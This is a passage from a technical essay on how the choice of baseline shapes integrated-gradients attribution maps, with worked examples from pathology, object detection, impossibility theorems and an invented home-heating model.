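The contrastive version clearly did better here, although its lead on lymph nodes almost vanished with a simpler classifier (0.965 against 0.962). But these results do not show that opposite-class baselines help, because every method that needed a baseline used the same one, and the plain gradient, which needs none, did as well as integrated gradients. The test also used opposite-class patches as fill, which may favour maps made with a matching baseline.

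An opposite-class baseline can also produce the map readers expect while hiding other features the model uses. Suppose a model's tumour score is 3 × tumour cells + 2 × pen ink, and pathologists have marked every slide with the same amount of ink. Against a normal slide, the tumour cells get 3 and the ink gets 0. Against a slide with neither tumour cells nor ink, the ink gets 2. The first map correctly describes what separates the tumour slide from a normal one, but it would mislead someone checking whether ink affects the score at all. It would also look convincing because it highlights what a pathologist hopes to see.

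The user also has to decide which class is the opposite one. If the model mistakes a normal slide for a tumour, the opposite class is tumour when the user goes by the true label, but normal when the user goes by the prediction. Vu and colleagues evaluated only slides that contain tumours. With three kinds of kidney cancer, a baseline that mixes two of them combines two comparisons, so the map doesn't separate what distinguishes the third kind from each of the others.

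### Does object detection refute the near-zero test?

Cui and Fan reject the near-zero criterion and argue that only the input should determine the baseline. Their main example is DETR, the object detector that still draws boxes when given a black image. For each object, it outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box. A class score of zero can mean that the object is absent, but a left-edge coordinate of zero only means that the box touches the left side of the picture. Cui and Fan consider it almost impossible to find an input that brings every output to its own zero point. In their view, the criterion seemed to work for classifiers only because softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, pushes most class probabilities close to zero.

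When a model predicts a coordinate, a baseline output near zero is not informative, because zero depends on where the programmer measures from. Suppose the model places a box's left edge at pixel 300 for a photograph and at pixel 250 for a black baseline image, so the attributions add up to 50. If the programmer measures from the right side of a 1,000-pixel-wide picture instead, the edge is at 700 for the photograph and 750 for the baseline, and the attributions add up to −50. Every attribution changes sign but keeps its size. A baseline with an output of 0 under the first convention has an output of 1,000 under the second.

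DETR limits where the near-zero criterion is useful, but it doesn't show that the criterion is wrong for classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended it so that people could read a map as shares of the score, and a class probability near zero at the baseline still allows that. Where the output at the baseline isn't near zero, readers have to remember that the map explains the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, which is how Cui and Fan want them to read every map.

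Cui and Fan's argument for black as the default is weaker. They say that people and models both understand images through pixel values, for which zero is the natural starting point. But many networks receive normalised pixels, for which zero is the average colour. Black can also be part of the object. They allow any other image as the baseline if the user wants a different comparison, which brings them close to the second position.

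They also propose to judge maps by attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the output. On 1,194 photographs, their version of integrated gradients explained DETR's class logits with an error of 2.66 using features from an early part of the network, and 0.50 using features from a later part. They used 256 steps, and 2,000 for the photographs with the largest relative errors, so the error can remain large even with many steps, which is a good reason to report it. But completeness holds for every baseline, so a small error is not evidence that black was a better choice than white or noise.

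### What a better baseline cannot fix

Many people want to learn from a map what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant or whether the model would respond to a change in a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that people cannot reliably answer such questions from integrated gradients or SHAP maps without further knowledge of the model.

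The proof covers methods with two properties. One is completeness. The other is that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. It also makes two assumptions:

- The user asks about a range of values around the feature's current value, and the baseline lies outside that range. For an average over many baselines, it is enough that some of them do.
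- The model could be any member of a flexible family, which can behave in any way inside the range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks are usually flexible enough.

Three models, each with one feature, show why the theorem holds. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. Each model is linear between the scores listed in the table. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0.

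| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

A slight increase in the feature raises model A's score and lowers model B's, but the feature's attribution is 1 in both. Models A and C behave identically from 0.9 to 1.1, but their attributions differ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any local behaviour and any attribution. If a rule based on the map is guaranteed to recognise a rising score with a probability of at least 0.8, its guaranteed probability of recognising a falling score is at most 0.2. Someone guessing without the map could do equally well.

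The theorem applies to every baseline outside the range, so a better baseline of the usual kind cannot avoid this problem. This includes black, blurred and opposite-class baselines where they differ enough from the input, as well as averaging over training samples. A baseline inside the range does avoid the problem. With a baseline of 0.95, the attributions for A, B and C are 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05, and all three signs are correct. But such a baseline is nearly the same as the input, so the user could learn as much from the gradient or from running the model at 1.05.

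The guarantee concerns the worst case, and maps might be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of small images. They tested whether the maps could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Setting the baseline to each feature's lowest value generally worked better than setting it to zero, but they saw no way to know this in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

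Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. For a watermark of 10 pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

The contrast is still valid under the theorem. A map with the 1850–1880 baseline still divides up the 1.3 °C difference between the two predictions, but a climate scientist can't use it to tell how the prediction would change if the Himalayas were slightly warmer.

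### A procedure

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026, but it is not an agreed standard. The third item is the baseline or, if there are many, their distribution and number. Other items include the exact output explained, the number of steps, and whether the picture shows signed or absolute attributions.

Their sample report for an image classifier specifies 200 steps and a baseline blurred with a width of 30 pixels. It omits the model's score on the blurred image, results for a second baseline, and the fill used for its insertion score. Another researcher could probably reproduce the map but could not tell how much it depends on the blur. The procedure below combines the checklist with checks from the other studies.

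1. State in words what the map compares the input with, before computing it.
2. Give the baseline's values as the model receives them, after any normalisation. For random baselines, also give the number of draws and the random seed.
3. Report the model's score at the input and at the baseline, and check that the attributions add up to the difference.
4. Count the features that equal or nearly equal the baseline, and look at their average gradients separately.
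5. Recompute the map with at least two other baselines.
6. Report how many of the top-ranked features the maps share, and whether the first one changes.

The fifth step needs some care, because changing the baseline may change the question. If the question is what made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880, an average of 1850–1880 from another climate run tests whether the answer is stable. Using 2025 as the baseline doesn't test this, because the map should then be different. It helps to include one baseline that keeps the question the same and one that changes it, and to label which is which.

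For photographs, the alternative baselines should not all be flat colours. Myana and colleagues found that flat colours gave nearly the same results as their default all-zero baseline. Four of their measures stayed within 0.7% of the flat-colour average on one model and within 4% on another, but the effect of uniform noise differed greatly between the two models. Flat colours matter more in ordinary integrated gradients, which has a difference factor that their method lacks, but the results are still a reason to include another type of baseline and test it on the model in question.

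Some recent papers already do part of this. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* recomputes its maps with a second baseline, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports the average and range of each method's test score across three baselines.

### An invented example

Suppose an energy company's model predicts a home's daily heating use in kWh:

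f = 30 + 10 × area + 6 × thermostat + 5 × boiler age − 8 × insulation

The company normalises every feature, so 0 is the city average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A customer's home has the values (1.5, 1, 1, −0.5), and the model predicts 60 kWh. The customer asks why this is more than other homes on the street use.

The appropriate baseline for this question is the average home on the street, encoded as (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The company also tries the street's median home, (1.5, 0.3, 0, 0.4), which is another version of the same comparison. The third baseline, a vector of zeros, represents the average home in the city, so using it answers a different question.

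| Baseline | Prediction at baseline | Floor area | Thermostat | Boiler age | Insulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street average | 41 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Street median | 43.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 5 | 7.2 |
| City average | 30 | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The attributions in each row add up to 60 minus the prediction at the baseline. Floor area equals its baseline value in the first two rows, so its attribution there is 0. Its gradient, however, is 10, the largest of the four.

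The company could then report that the model expects this home to use 19 kWh a day more than the average home on its street. Thin insulation accounts for 8 of these, a warm thermostat for 6 and an old boiler for 5. Floor area gets no credit because the homes are the same size, although the model uses it. If the baseline is the street median instead, the top three features are the same, but the second and third swap places. If the baseline is the city average, floor area ranks first and only two of the original three stay in the top three.
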